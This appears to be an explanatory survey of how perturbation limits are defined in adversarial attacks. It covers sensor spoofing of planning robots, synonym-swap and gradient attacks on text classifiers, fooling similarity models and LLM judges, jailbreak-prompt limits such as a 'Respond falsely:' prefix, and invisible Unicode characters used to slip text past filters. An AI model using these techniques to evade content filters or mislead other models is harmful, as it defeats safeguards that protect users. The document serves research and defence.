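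Finding the best map is NP-hard. Rahmani and colleagues prove this by turning the knapsack problem into a sensor problem. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag of limited capacity can hold. For each item, they create a place that the robot visits with a probability proportional to the item's value. The robot normally acts correctly there, but if the attacker disguises the place as one particular other place, the robot takes the wrong action and ends up at the decoy. The disguise costs the item's weight, and every other alteration has infinite cost. If the attacker's budget equals the bag's capacity, the best set of disguises corresponds to the most valuable set of items that fits in the bag.

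Their example has weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, values of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a capacity of 7. The best selection is the items with weights 1, 2 and 4, which have a total value of 100. This corresponds to a 25% chance of reaching the decoy, because the construction sends the robot to a harmless place half of the time. An attacker who chose items by value per unit of weight would take those with weights 1, 2 and 3, for a total value of 90, and leave one unit of capacity unused.

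To solve actual cases, Rahmani and colleagues write the problem as a mixed integer linear program, a standard form for which fast software exists. A variable x(o, o′) is 1 if o becomes o′ and 0 if it does not, so these variables are themselves a substitution matrix. (Each row must contain exactly one 1. The printed program leaves that condition out, and without it one observation could count as several at once.) Other variables, z, give the probability of reaching the decoy from each situation. The equations for z contain products of an x and a z, which a linear program cannot handle, so a new variable l replaces each product, subject to

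$$0\le l\le z,\qquad l\le x,\qquad l\ge z-(1-x)$$

These conditions force l to equal z when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0. Another constraint keeps the first observation unchanged, because the robot's starting position is known.

The main experiment uses a 5 by 5 grid. A robot must cross between opposite corners without entering a dangerous cell in the middle. It moves as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. Seven sensors cover parts of the grid, and the other cells all produce the same blank reading. Without tampering, the robot enters the dangerous cell with probability 0.085. When the attacker can make one alteration, that probability rises to 0.720. It is 0.861 with two alterations, 0.862 with three and 0.864 with four, and allowing more does not raise it further.

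A single alteration has such a large effect because the robot passes the relevant sensor on most runs, and a wrong turn there leads straight to the danger. The adversary's best single alteration replaces sensor 1's reading with sensor 3's. A band would not help, because the sensor numbers are arbitrary names. A band of width 1 would rule out replacing 1 with 3 but still allow replacing it with 2, and the robot turns north instead of east on either reading. Useful replacement costs would have to reflect how hard each sensor is to spoof, or which of its readings the robot would flag as implausible.

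### Neighbouring cells on a map

Locations can be close to or far from each other, but a single ordered scale can't capture those distances. If the cells of a 5 by 5 grid are numbered from 0 to 24, row by row, cells 4 and 5 are one apart in number but at opposite edges of the map, while cells 2 and 7 touch but are five apart in number. The substitution matrix therefore has to be based on the cells' positions on the map. If a cell may be replaced only by itself or by a cell that shares an edge with it, 105 of the matrix's 625 entries are allowed.

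Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested this limit on a program that learns by trial and error to cross such a grid. Each step costs a point, a cell with gold earns 10 and ends the episode, and a cell with a bomb costs 10 and also ends it. At every step the attacker may report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, which leaves at most five possible reports. The program's real position does not change. Venkatesh and colleagues treat this neighbourhood as the discrete counterpart of the l_∞ ball that they use on continuous maps. (Strictly, an l_∞ ball of radius 1 would include the diagonal neighbours as well, nine cells in all.)

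The limit barely protected an ordinary learner, though it sounds tight. Across 500 training runs, the learner averaged 7.35 points without an attacker and −612 against attackers trained to exploit its way of choosing moves. Venkatesh and colleagues also took each run's worst result over all the attackers, and these averaged −969. An episode stops after 1,000 steps, so in a typical worst case the learner wandered almost until the end without finding the gold. Misreporting a single cell at every step is enough to keep it going in a loop.

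They also tested a cautious learner that knows the limit. It keeps a list of the cells it could be in, given everything it has seen and done, and picks the action whose worst outcome across those cells is least bad. Attackers that could not see the list brought it down to −159 on average, and attackers that could see it brought it down to −435, although both were allowed the same changes. The learner's caution also hurt its performance with no attacker present, when it averaged −687 and reached the 1,000-step limit in about 70% of episodes. Between three and four cells usually remained possible, and near the bomb hardly any move looks safe from all of them.

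Venkatesh and colleagues think this heavy loss likely occurs because one cell is a large error on so small a map. Their results on a continuous map support this. That map is a square with sides of length 5, and the attacker may shift each reported coordinate by up to 0.25. The cautious learner's average score fell from 3.7 without an attacker to 2.0 against one tailored to it, while the ordinary learner's fell from 4.1 to −20.8. The continuous test differs in other respects, including a cap of 100 steps, so scores are not comparable across the two maps. Even so, the width of a band is hard to interpret without the size of the scale.

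### When chance decides the replacement

Some attackers cannot choose each replacement, or prefer to be unpredictable. A *kernel* K(o′|o) describes their replacements by giving the probability that the victim sees o′ when the true symbol is o, so each row of the matrix K sums to 1. A banded kernel has K(o′|o) = 0 whenever o and o′ are more than w levels apart.

If an attacker lowers each of the ten pump readings by one level with probability 0.2, the log-odds fall from 4 to 3 on average. They turn negative only if at least nine readings drop, which has a probability of about four in a million. Random changes are far weaker here than chosen ones, even within the same band.

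Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, tested kernels without a band. In one test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent listening for it hears it behind the correct door 85% of the time. A correct sound raises the agent's belief in the correct door from 50% to 85%. A false sound lowers it to 15%, and a second false sound lowers it to 3%. One kernel replaces the sound with a random one, another always reports the wrong door, and a third, milder one only makes correct sounds less frequent. They found that such kernels could substantially lower the agent's rewards. The harm depends on the agent still trusting the sound. An agent that knew the reports were always wrong could reverse them, but random reports would be useless even to an agent that knew they were random.

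A budget for a random attacker often limits the expected cost, which allows large changes if they are rare. An average of 0.2 levels per reading permits a shift of one level in a fifth of the readings, or of six levels in one reading out of thirty. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) sets this kind of limit on changes of meaning. It groups signals into classes of synonyms and, in one version, assigns a cost of 1 to any change from one class to another. The budget then caps the probability of changing class, so at a budget of zero the attacker can only swap signals within a class.

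Replacement probabilities also don't limit the total number of changes. *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences* (2018), which models intruders who disguise the steps of a computer break-in, treats this as a shortcoming and adds a parameter for how many of the N steps the intruder may alter. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, study attacks on a related kind of model that infers hidden states from a sequence.

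### Moving symbols instead of replacing them

A band can also limit how far a symbol moves. Each symbol keeps its value but may shift by at most w places. With w = 1, the attacker can swap neighbouring letters, which turns "bridge" into "brigde" and "safe" into "saef" but cannot turn "now" into "not". Turning "stop" into "tops" requires w = 3, because the "s" moves three places. The limit does not always preserve meaning, since one swap turns "united" into "untied".

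*Correlation for permutations* (2019) calls a permutation a "t-band permutation" if no element moves more than t places. Tamo and Schwartz (2009), in *Correcting Limited-Magnitude Errors in the Rank-Modulation Scheme*, reached the same structure from flash memory, which can store data in the ranking of its cells by charge. A small disturbance in charge cannot move a cell far in the ranking. They describe the permitted moves with a "banded Toeplitz matrix", which has a 1 in row i, column j wherever |i − j| ≤ r.

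If each item may move at most one place, very few rearrangements are allowed. The last item either stays where it is or swaps with its neighbour, so the count for n items is the count for n − 1 plus the count for n − 2. The counts for one to six items are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, while six items have 720 possible orders. For ten items, the count is 89 out of more than 3.6 million.

In *Time Is All It Takes*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked spiking neural networks, which process brief pulses, or spikes, instead of continuous values. They used data from cameras that signal when the brightness at a point changes, and they divided each recording into ten time bins. The attacker may shift spikes in time but may not add, remove or merge any. They set separate limits on how many bins each spike may move (the l_∞ norm), the total of all the shifts (l_1) and the number of spikes moved (l_0).

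On recordings of hand gestures, an attack that could move each spike by at most one bin fooled one network 98.9% of the time. This is less surprising given that a recording has about 160,000 spikes and all of them may move. When the limit was instead on the number of spikes moved, and each could go to any free bin, the attack succeeded 27.7% of the time with 1,000 spikes, 67.9% with 2,000 and 98.5% with 4,000, which is about 2.5% of the spikes. Training a network against the one-bin attack lowered its accuracy on unaltered recordings from 95% to 23%, and its accuracy under attack was only 10%.

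Such attacks work only on models that use the order or timing of their input. The pump program adds up its readings, so rearranging them would leave its log-odds at +4.

### Limits within a sliding window

A cap on the whole sequence still lets an attacker concentrate all the changes in one place. With 1,000 sensor readings and a limit of 10%, an attacker can replace 100 readings in a row and erase the sensor's entire record of that period. A *sliding-window limit* applies the cap to every stretch of a given length. Allowing at most 5 changes in any 50 consecutive readings keeps the overall limit at 10% but prevents the attacker from erasing a long stretch.

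Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Window Adversarial Channels*, study this limit for a jammer who interferes with a transmission. They justify it on the grounds that a transmitter or jammer can use only so much energy in a given time. The jammer knows the code but not which message the sender chose. In one case, the sender transmits zeros and ones, with at most a share q of ones, and the jammer may flip up to a share p of the bits. If q is no larger than p and there are no windows, the jammer can prevent reliable communication by picking another valid message at random and flipping the bits where that message has a one. The receiver then sees a mixture of two valid messages and cannot tell which one the sender chose.

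Windows can defeat this strategy. Suppose q is 0.15, p is 0.2, and the sender's windows are twice as long as the jammer's. The sender can fill 30% of one block with ones and put none in the next, and still average 15% over its longer window. The jammer may flip only 20% of the bits in any of its short windows, so it cannot imitate the dense blocks. The sender uses these blocks to deliver a short key, which lets the receiver pick the right message from a short list of candidates. By Dey and colleagues' formula, the sender can convey about 0.15 bits of information per transmitted bit, up from zero. The result holds for long transmissions, with windows that grow with the message but make up a shrinking share of it.

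Coding theorists also study the opposite arrangement, a burst, in which all the changes fall within one short stretch. Ten interior readings, with a band of width 1 and at most two changes, gave 201 possible sequences. If two changes must be next to each other, 57 remain. If at most one of any five consecutive readings may change, 81 remain.

For the pump, the window alone is weak protection. The attacker can no longer change both 3s, because they are neighbours, but can still lower the log-odds to −1 by changing the first reading from 3 to −3 and the last from 1 to −3. Adding a band of width 1 keeps the log-odds at +3 or above.

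## Limits on meaning, grammar and fluency in text

Words have no natural order like the levels of a sensor, so a band can't keep a replacement word close to the original. People who attack text classifiers usually look for words with nearly the same meaning, then check that the altered text still reads properly. Morris and colleagues sorted the limits on such changes into four kinds. They illustrated each with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it:

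| Limit | What it requires | A version that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect an alteration | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

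Overlap limits include the edit distance. The last version is suspicious because nobody recorded the word "gonna" until 1806.

Few attackers need to stay within all four limits. Someone who alters a plagiarised essay to get it past a checker needs correct grammar, but someone who alters a pirated PDF can leave signs of tampering, because the people who download it don't mind them if the content is intact. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting. For example, a sentence that suits a small child's homework would stand out in an academic paper.

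The limit on meaning is mainly meant to keep the correct answer fixed, and it usually does. But if the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer without changing the meaning.

### Filtering the words, then the whole text

A typical attack enforces these limits in two stages. The first restricts the replacements for each word, and it removes nearly all of the possible texts. If each word of a 20-word text has ten permitted synonyms, the number of texts with at most two changes is

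$$1+20\cdot 10+190\cdot 10^2=19{,}201$$

If the attacker can choose freely from 30,000 words, there are about 171 billion possible texts. An attacker testing a thousand texts per second would finish the shorter list in 20 seconds.

The second stage checks the whole text, because a word can be a fair synonym on its own but wrong in its sentence. For example, the synonym attack TextFooler changed a description of a film from "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

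Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe how TextFooler works. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence in the correct label drops. Then, starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 replacements whose word vectors are close to the original's, and discards those that are a different part of speech. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

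$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum for a replacement word, though Morris and colleagues report that minimum as 0.5. The vectors come from a set whose designers moved synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "good" and "bad", which occur in much the same contexts, have similar vectors. Some attacks still use ordinary vectors, including the one in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

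In the second stage, TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the text and encodes the original and changed texts with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that represents a whole text as one vector. It rejects the candidate if the cosine between the two vectors is too low. If any of the surviving candidates fools the model, the attack uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise it makes the most damaging replacement and moves on to the next word.

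TextFooler's similarity threshold for whole texts was lenient. On short news items, it changed 22% of the words on average to fool BERT, and the altered texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 to the originals. Morris and colleagues later used human ratings to set minimum similarities of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts. With these minimums and an added grammar check, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

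The effect of a similarity limit also depends on which two texts the attack compares. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler compares the altered text with the source, but their printed pseudocode compares each new version with the previous one. If the minimum cosine similarity is 0.9, each replacement can move the text by an angle of about 26 degrees. Three replacements could therefore leave it up to 78 degrees from the original, with a cosine of about 0.2. The image attack in which Fort found a bug exceeded its pixel budget in the same way.

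Changing one word in a 200-word review barely moves the vector for the whole review, so a fixed similarity threshold allows more changes in longer texts. TextFooler compensates by comparing only a window of 15 words around each change.

Grammar is easier to check automatically. Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, a grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules, and found that 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by GeneticAttack had more errors than the originals. People rarely make some of these errors. In 3,115 examples, the number of plural words after "a" or "an", as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294, and the number of wrong verb forms, such as "can't compares", rose from 25 to 328.

 

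Fluency checks use a language model, which estimates how likely each word is given the words before it. *Perplexity* summarises these estimates for a text of n words:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Gibberish scores far higher, but a correct sentence with rare words can too. Other attacks apply the language model to single words. As listed in the software library *TextAttack* (2020), GeneticAttack considers at most eight candidates per word, keeps the four that a language model scores best, and changes at most 20% of the words.

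### Weighing damage in translation

A translation model should change its output when the meaning of its input changes. Michel and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if it destroys more meaning in the output than in the input. Let x be the original sentence, x̂ the altered one and y a correct translation of x. The model translates x as y_M and x̂ as ŷ_M. With similarity scores s between 0 and 1, the test is

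$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)-s_{\text{tgt}}(y,\hat y_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)}\Big),\qquad s_{\text{src}}(x,\hat x)+d_{\text{tgt}}>1$$

Here d_tgt is the share of the translation's original score that the attack removed. The input lost 1 − s_src, so s_src + d_tgt exceeds 1 exactly when the output lost more than the input.

To measure the similarity s, Michel and colleagues used chrF, which compares two texts by the short runs of characters they share. It matched human ratings better than the two other measures they tried. In one French sentence, misspelling three words left a similarity of 0.81, but the translation shrank to ".. de plus" and lost 84% of its score. Similarity and lost score add up to 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded. In the much shorter "C'était en Juillet 1969", two misspellings lowered the similarity to 0.54 and the translation's score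 didn't fall. The sum was therefore 0.54, and the attack failed.

They then compared three kinds of change, with three replacements per sentence. These are the averages for a word-based recurrent network translating French into English:

| Permitted replacement | Input similarity | Output loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
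| The same word with letters swapped | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

Free replacement damaged the output most, but it damaged the input just as much. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that a measure based on shared characters somewhat favors the letter swaps.

Training the model only on altered sentences, paired with the original translations, lowered its score on ordinary French text from 55.7 to 53.4 with free replacement, but only to 55.6 with letter swaps. The larger drop is further evidence that free replacement changes the correct answer.

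The test lets an attack change more of the input's meaning if it does more damage to the translation. For example, an attack that keeps only 40% of the meaning still passes if the translation loses 70% of its score.

### Penalties in place of hard limits

A hard limit rejects every text beyond a threshold ε. A penalty lets the attacker exceed any threshold at a price λ:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell(x')\ \text{ subject to }\ \rho(x,x')\le\epsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{x'}\ \ell(x')+\lambda\,\rho(x,x')$$

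Here ℓ is the attack's loss, which falls as the model gets closer to a mistake, and ρ measures how much the text differs from the original. The penalty suits attacks that use gradients to adjust many numbers at once. These attacks normally don't work on text because there are no intermediate values between one word and another. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem with an attack called GBDA, which searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text.

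GBDA uses a table of scores Θ, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores in a row and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probability of each token at that position. At the start, the original token has a score of 12 or 15 and all others have 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%.

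The attack then has to draw tokens from these probabilities in a way that still has a gradient. One way to draw a token is to add random noise g from a Gumbel distribution to every score and pick the token with the highest total. That choice is all or nothing, so GBDA replaces it with a smooth version, the *Gumbel-softmax*:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

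The result is a blend of tokens, and the temperature T controls how mixed it is. Suppose only "film" and "movie" are possible, with totals of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the blend is 73% "film" and 27% "movie", and at T = 0.1 it is more than 99.99% "film". The target model receives the average of the two word vectors, weighted by these percentages. No real text produces such an input, but the attack uses it only during the search.

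GBDA adjusts Θ to minimise the average over such draws of

$$\ell(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\big(1-R(x,\tilde\pi)\big)$$

The loss ℓ reaches zero once a wrong label scores higher than the correct one by a set margin. A larger margin doesn't reduce the loss further, so the penalties then move the text back towards the original. The fluency penalty, NLL, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives the text. R is BERTScore, which gives each token a vector that depends on its context, matches each original token with the most similar one in the altered text, and averages the similarities of these pairs, giving rare tokens more weight.

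GBDA adjusts token probabilities for 100 rounds, then samples up to 100 texts from them, stopping when the model misclassifies one. On news items, this cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5%, and the altered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the originals.

The penalties did not reliably preserve meaning. In a news item about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey, GBDA replaced the country with "Barcelona". Without the fluency penalty, the text still named the country but contained strings such as "accessrage". In another example, "There is no assigned value" became "There is varying assigned value", so a different answer from the model was justified. Guo and colleagues nevertheless present this example as a successful attack.

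With a similarity weight of 20, a 0.1 drop in BERTScore raises the penalty by 2, so the attacker accepts the change if it lowers ℓ by more than 2. With a weight of 200, ℓ must fall by more than 20. Neither weight sets a maximum loss of similarity, so a success rate obtained with penalties isn't measured over a stated perturbation set.

Penalties can also miss texts that a hard limit would find. Take three candidates:

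| Candidate | Distance ρ | Loss ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 |

The attacker picks B under a hard limit of 0.2 but never under a penalty, because B beats A only if λ is below 10 and beats C only if λ is above 40. A simple way to add the missing maximum is to search with penalties and then apply a hard limit to the results. Guo and colleagues mention this option but didn't use it.

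### When the similarity model makes the mistake

Sentence encoders and BERTScore are neural networks, and an attack can fool them too. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives an example from a task where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side. An attack changed the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier's answer changed from "follows" to "contradicts". The new answer is correct, but the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the two versions a cosine similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a threshold of 0.9 would record an error by the classifier when the encoder had made the error. Morris calls a text that fools the similarity model a *second-order adversarial example*.

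To measure the problem, Morris attacked the similarity models directly by replacing at least three words with antonyms. The attack succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the threshold. Morris applied the same threshold to an ordinary synonym attack on a classifier. He then varied the threshold, plotted the successes of the ordinary attack against those of the antonym attack, and scaled the area under the curve to lie between 0 and 1. The area is larger for a good similarity model because, as the threshold falls, many ordinary attacks succeed before antonym attacks do.

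Across nine combinations of classifier and dataset, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder scored higher in all nine, though once by only 0.001. Ordinary attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks at any given threshold. But an ordinary attack can succeed by changing one word, whereas the antonym attack needed three words with suitable antonyms, so the difference doesn't mean that most published attacks are valid.

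Morris also tested how well the two measures separate paraphrases from other pairs. The figures below are the probability that a random paraphrase scores higher than a random non-paraphrase, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Test | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs of questions | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| Pairs with nearly the same words | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

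Both measures do worst on pairs that share most of their words, which are the pairs that word-swapping attacks produce. A stricter threshold helps only partly. In one film review, changing "please those who love movies" to "displease those who hate movies" and "young" to "old" left a cosine similarity of 0.92. A harmless pair of synonym swaps in the same review scored 0.96, so the threshold of 0.98 would reject both versions.

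High similarity scores are therefore weak evidence that an attack preserved meaning. Word-swapping attacks on scientific papers in *Breaking the Reviewer* have BERTScores above 0.98, but BERTScore was the weaker measure in Morris's direct attacks. Older measures are still in use. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reports cosine similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder and the percentage of tokens changed, and *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies TextAttack's limits on meaning and grammar to exam-style questions.

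### Language models as judges

Two questions can be very similar and have different answers. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for p in 24 = 2p and in 24 = 3p. It replaces similarity with *equivalence*, which requires each text to imply the other. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" is equivalent to the first question, but the second is not.

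One attack uses a language model to propose rephrasings of a question and a stronger model to check them. The checker accepts a rephrasing only if it and the original question imply each other, and if it adds no information, omits nothing essential, keeps the meaning and has the same correct answer. The attack keeps the accepted versions that make a chosen wrong answer most likely, then rephrases those again. With 30 tries per question, it led Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to give wrong answers with faulty explanations on 37% of questions, compared with 10% for the original wording.

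Liang and colleagues report almost no equivalence errors, but they measured these with the same checker that had filtered the rephrasings. Two human annotators in their study agreed with only 77% and 68% of the checker's acceptances in a sample. Some of the attack's successes may therefore come from questions whose meaning had changed.

A strong checker also takes too much computation to run on thousands of candidates. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) altered questions to systems that answer from supplied documents, to see whether the answers stopped matching the documents. When searching for attacks that swap single tokens, they use a cosine-similarity threshold, which needs little computation, and then apply a language-model judge to the final text. An attack that the judge rejects counts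 as a failure.

Against Llama 3.1 8B, a gradient-guided attack that swapped tokens in financial questions succeeded 5% of the time, while a version of SECA, which rephrases questions, succeeded 34%. The rephrased questions were also more fluent, with an average perplexity of 72 compared with 400 for the token swaps. A limit on the number of changed words would have excluded many such rephrasings, even though they preserve meaning better than the swaps do.

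Language models used to judge whether a changed text keeps its meaning can also be fooled. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) found that a Llama 3 judge gave high similarity scores to texts that kept only fragments of the original. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such judges as broadly open to manipulation and reports that changing only the prompt template can shift their robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

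### Prompts with no original

These checks all compare an altered text with its original. A jailbreak prompt has no original, so any limit has to apply to the prompt itself, usually to its length or fluency.

Limiting an adversary to a short addition still leaves many options. One attack that Sharma and colleagues adapted adds at most three tokens to the end of a question, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token endings. They assume that these endings are neutral in meaning, which the limit on length doesn't guarantee.

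A cap on perplexity excludes gibberish, but it still allows fluent text that changes what the model is asked to do. Liang and colleagues give the example of putting "Respond falsely:" before a question. The resulting prompt is natural, and a model that gives a wrong answer has followed the instruction.

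## What readers notice

Readers can see almost any change to a text. The exception is a change that only swaps characters for identical-looking ones or adds invisible ones. A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, called code points, and draws a shape on the screen for each one. *Unicode*, the standard that assigns these numbers, covered 143,859 characters in 2021, and some of them look identical. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "a" have different code points but usually the same shape. A few characters have no shape at all, such as those that control whether neighbouring letters join up.

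A language model receives the stored text, while a person sees only the displayed one. Write r(x) for the picture that a computer draws from the stored text x. A change is literally invisible if

$$r(x')=r(x)$$

For a photograph, a budget of zero leaves only the original. Here it leaves an unlimited number of altered texts, because the attacker can keep adding characters that have no shape. With three kinds of invisible character to choose from, a 100-character sentence has

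$$\binom{105}{5}\cdot 3^5\approx 2.3\times 10^{10}$$

versions with exactly five of them added, and all 23 billion look the same.

### Attacks that nobody can see

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four kinds of invisible change:

| Kind of change | How the stored text differs | Characters per change |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | It has an extra character without a shape | 1 |
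| Look-alike | It has a different character with the same or nearly the same shape | 1 |
| Reordering | Its characters are in another order, and control marks restore the usual order on screen | 10 |
| Deletion | It has an extra character and a command that erases it on screen | 2 |

In one study, attackers could make up to five changes per text and used an automatic search to find the most damaging ones. The search needed only the model's outputs. One of the models judges whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker picked one of these three answers at random as the target. The model gave the target answer about a third of the time when the text was unchanged, and 80% of the time under the best attacks with five changes.

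IBM's detector of abusive comments lost up to 75% of its performance to the other three kinds of change, but invisible characters had no effect on it. Boucher and colleagues think that the program which prepares text for the detector probably discards them. Google's search engine did not. It returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life" and none for a version that contained 250 invisible characters. (They reported the problem to the company before publishing.)

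Boucher and colleagues judged invisibility by how standard software displays a text, without testing it on readers. This is convincing for characters with no shape, but less so for look-alikes, because two letters that match in one font may differ in another.

One defence is to turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software, so that the model receives only what a person would see. For an English-to-French translation model, this stopped every attack except some that used look-alike characters. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread them.

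### Measuring how alike two characters look

Most look-alike characters are similar rather than identical, so a limit on changes in appearance needs a measure of how different two characters look. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) represents each character as a 24-by-24-pixel image and lists its 576 brightness values as a vector. The cosine between two such vectors measures how alike the characters look, just as the cosine between word vectors measures closeness in meaning.

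In a picture of five rows and three columns, with ink counted as 1 and blank paper as 0, the letter "l" fills all five cells of the middle column, and "i" fills four of them, with a gap below the dot. Their cosine is 4/√(5 × 4), or about 0.89. But if the "l" moves one column to the side, its cosine with the original is 0, although a reader would still see the same letter. Pixel distances between photographs have the same weakness. Eger and colleagues noticed a related problem with size, since a small raised "s" scores as quite unlike a normal one.

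A similar-looking character can also be a different letter, so replacing "h" with "b" may change the word. Eger and colleagues therefore made two more lists of replacements. One contains characters that Unicode's official names describe as versions of the same letter. The other has a single accented version of each letter.

Six people then tried to type the original sentences from altered ones. Even when 80% of the characters could be replaced, they got at least 93% of all characters right on every list. With the simple accents, they recovered 75% of the sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% for unaltered sentences, so the accents made practically no difference.

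Language software from that time did far worse. Programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60% of their usual score when 40% of the characters were changed. The largest drop on any task was 82%. The simple accents lowered the programs' scores about as much as the more varied list did, although people found the accents much easier to read.

The experiment tested whether people could still read the text, which is all that matters to someone trying to post an insult past a filter. It doesn't show that the changes would escape notice, because these readers could see the accents.

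Eger and colleagues also tried to protect the programs by replacing every unusual character with the ordinary one that looks most like it. This undid nearly all the damage from simple accents, but it slightly hurt performance on unaltered text because it also changed genuine foreign words. Against the more varied list, the best defence on most tasks was to train the model on altered text and give it pictures of the characters as input. With half of the characters eligible for replacement, this combination raised the word-labelling score by about 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for the training alone.

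### What Unicode normalisation removes

Unicode can represent the same text in more than one way. The letter "ü", for example, can be one character or a "u" followed by a separate character for the dots. *Normalisation* converts such alternatives to a single form, and the Unicode standard defines four versions of it. NFC and NFD merge only spellings that count as the same text. NFKC and NFKD also merge variants such as circled and plain numbers. Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* gives the example of the joined character "fi" and the separate letters "f" and "i".

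| Two stored versions | NFC and NFD | NFKC and NFKD |
|---|---|---|
| "ü" as one character or as two | merge them | merge them |
| Joined "fi" and separate "f", "i" | keep them apart | merge them |
| Raised 9 and ordinary 9 | keep them apart | merge them |
| Latin "a" and Cyrillic "a" | keep them apart | keep them apart |
| A word with and without an invisible joiner | keep them apart | keep them apart |

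The stronger forms of Unicode normalization can destroy meaning, for example by turning 2⁹ (512) into 29, but they still don't remove the two kinds of change that matter most for invisible attacks.

Another test from the same standard deals with both. According to RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable*, the program reduces each text to a "skeleton" by normalising it, removing characters that have no shape, replacing look-alikes with one agreed character, and normalising it again. If two texts have the same skeleton, a person could confuse them.

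Deleting every invisible character from ordinary text would do harm, because some languages need them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character and "names of" without it. The character stops the letters around it from joining. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" also depends on an invisible character. For names such as web addresses, the standard advises allowing these characters only in contexts where a language needs them.

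### How newer language models cope

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, used invisible characters to stop people from cheating in online exams. A candidate sees a normal question, but a chatbot that receives a copy of it gets one or more invisible characters after every visible one. Here is the share of school maths problems that two models from 2025 solved:

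| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 70.6% |

The invisible characters break words into single letters, but that alone does little damage. When Zhuo and colleagues fed problems to a slightly larger Qwen3 model letter by letter, without adding anything, it still solved 93.0%. The model's main difficulty is separating the text from the noise. With one insertion, telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noisy characters raised its score from 57.5% to 72.8%.

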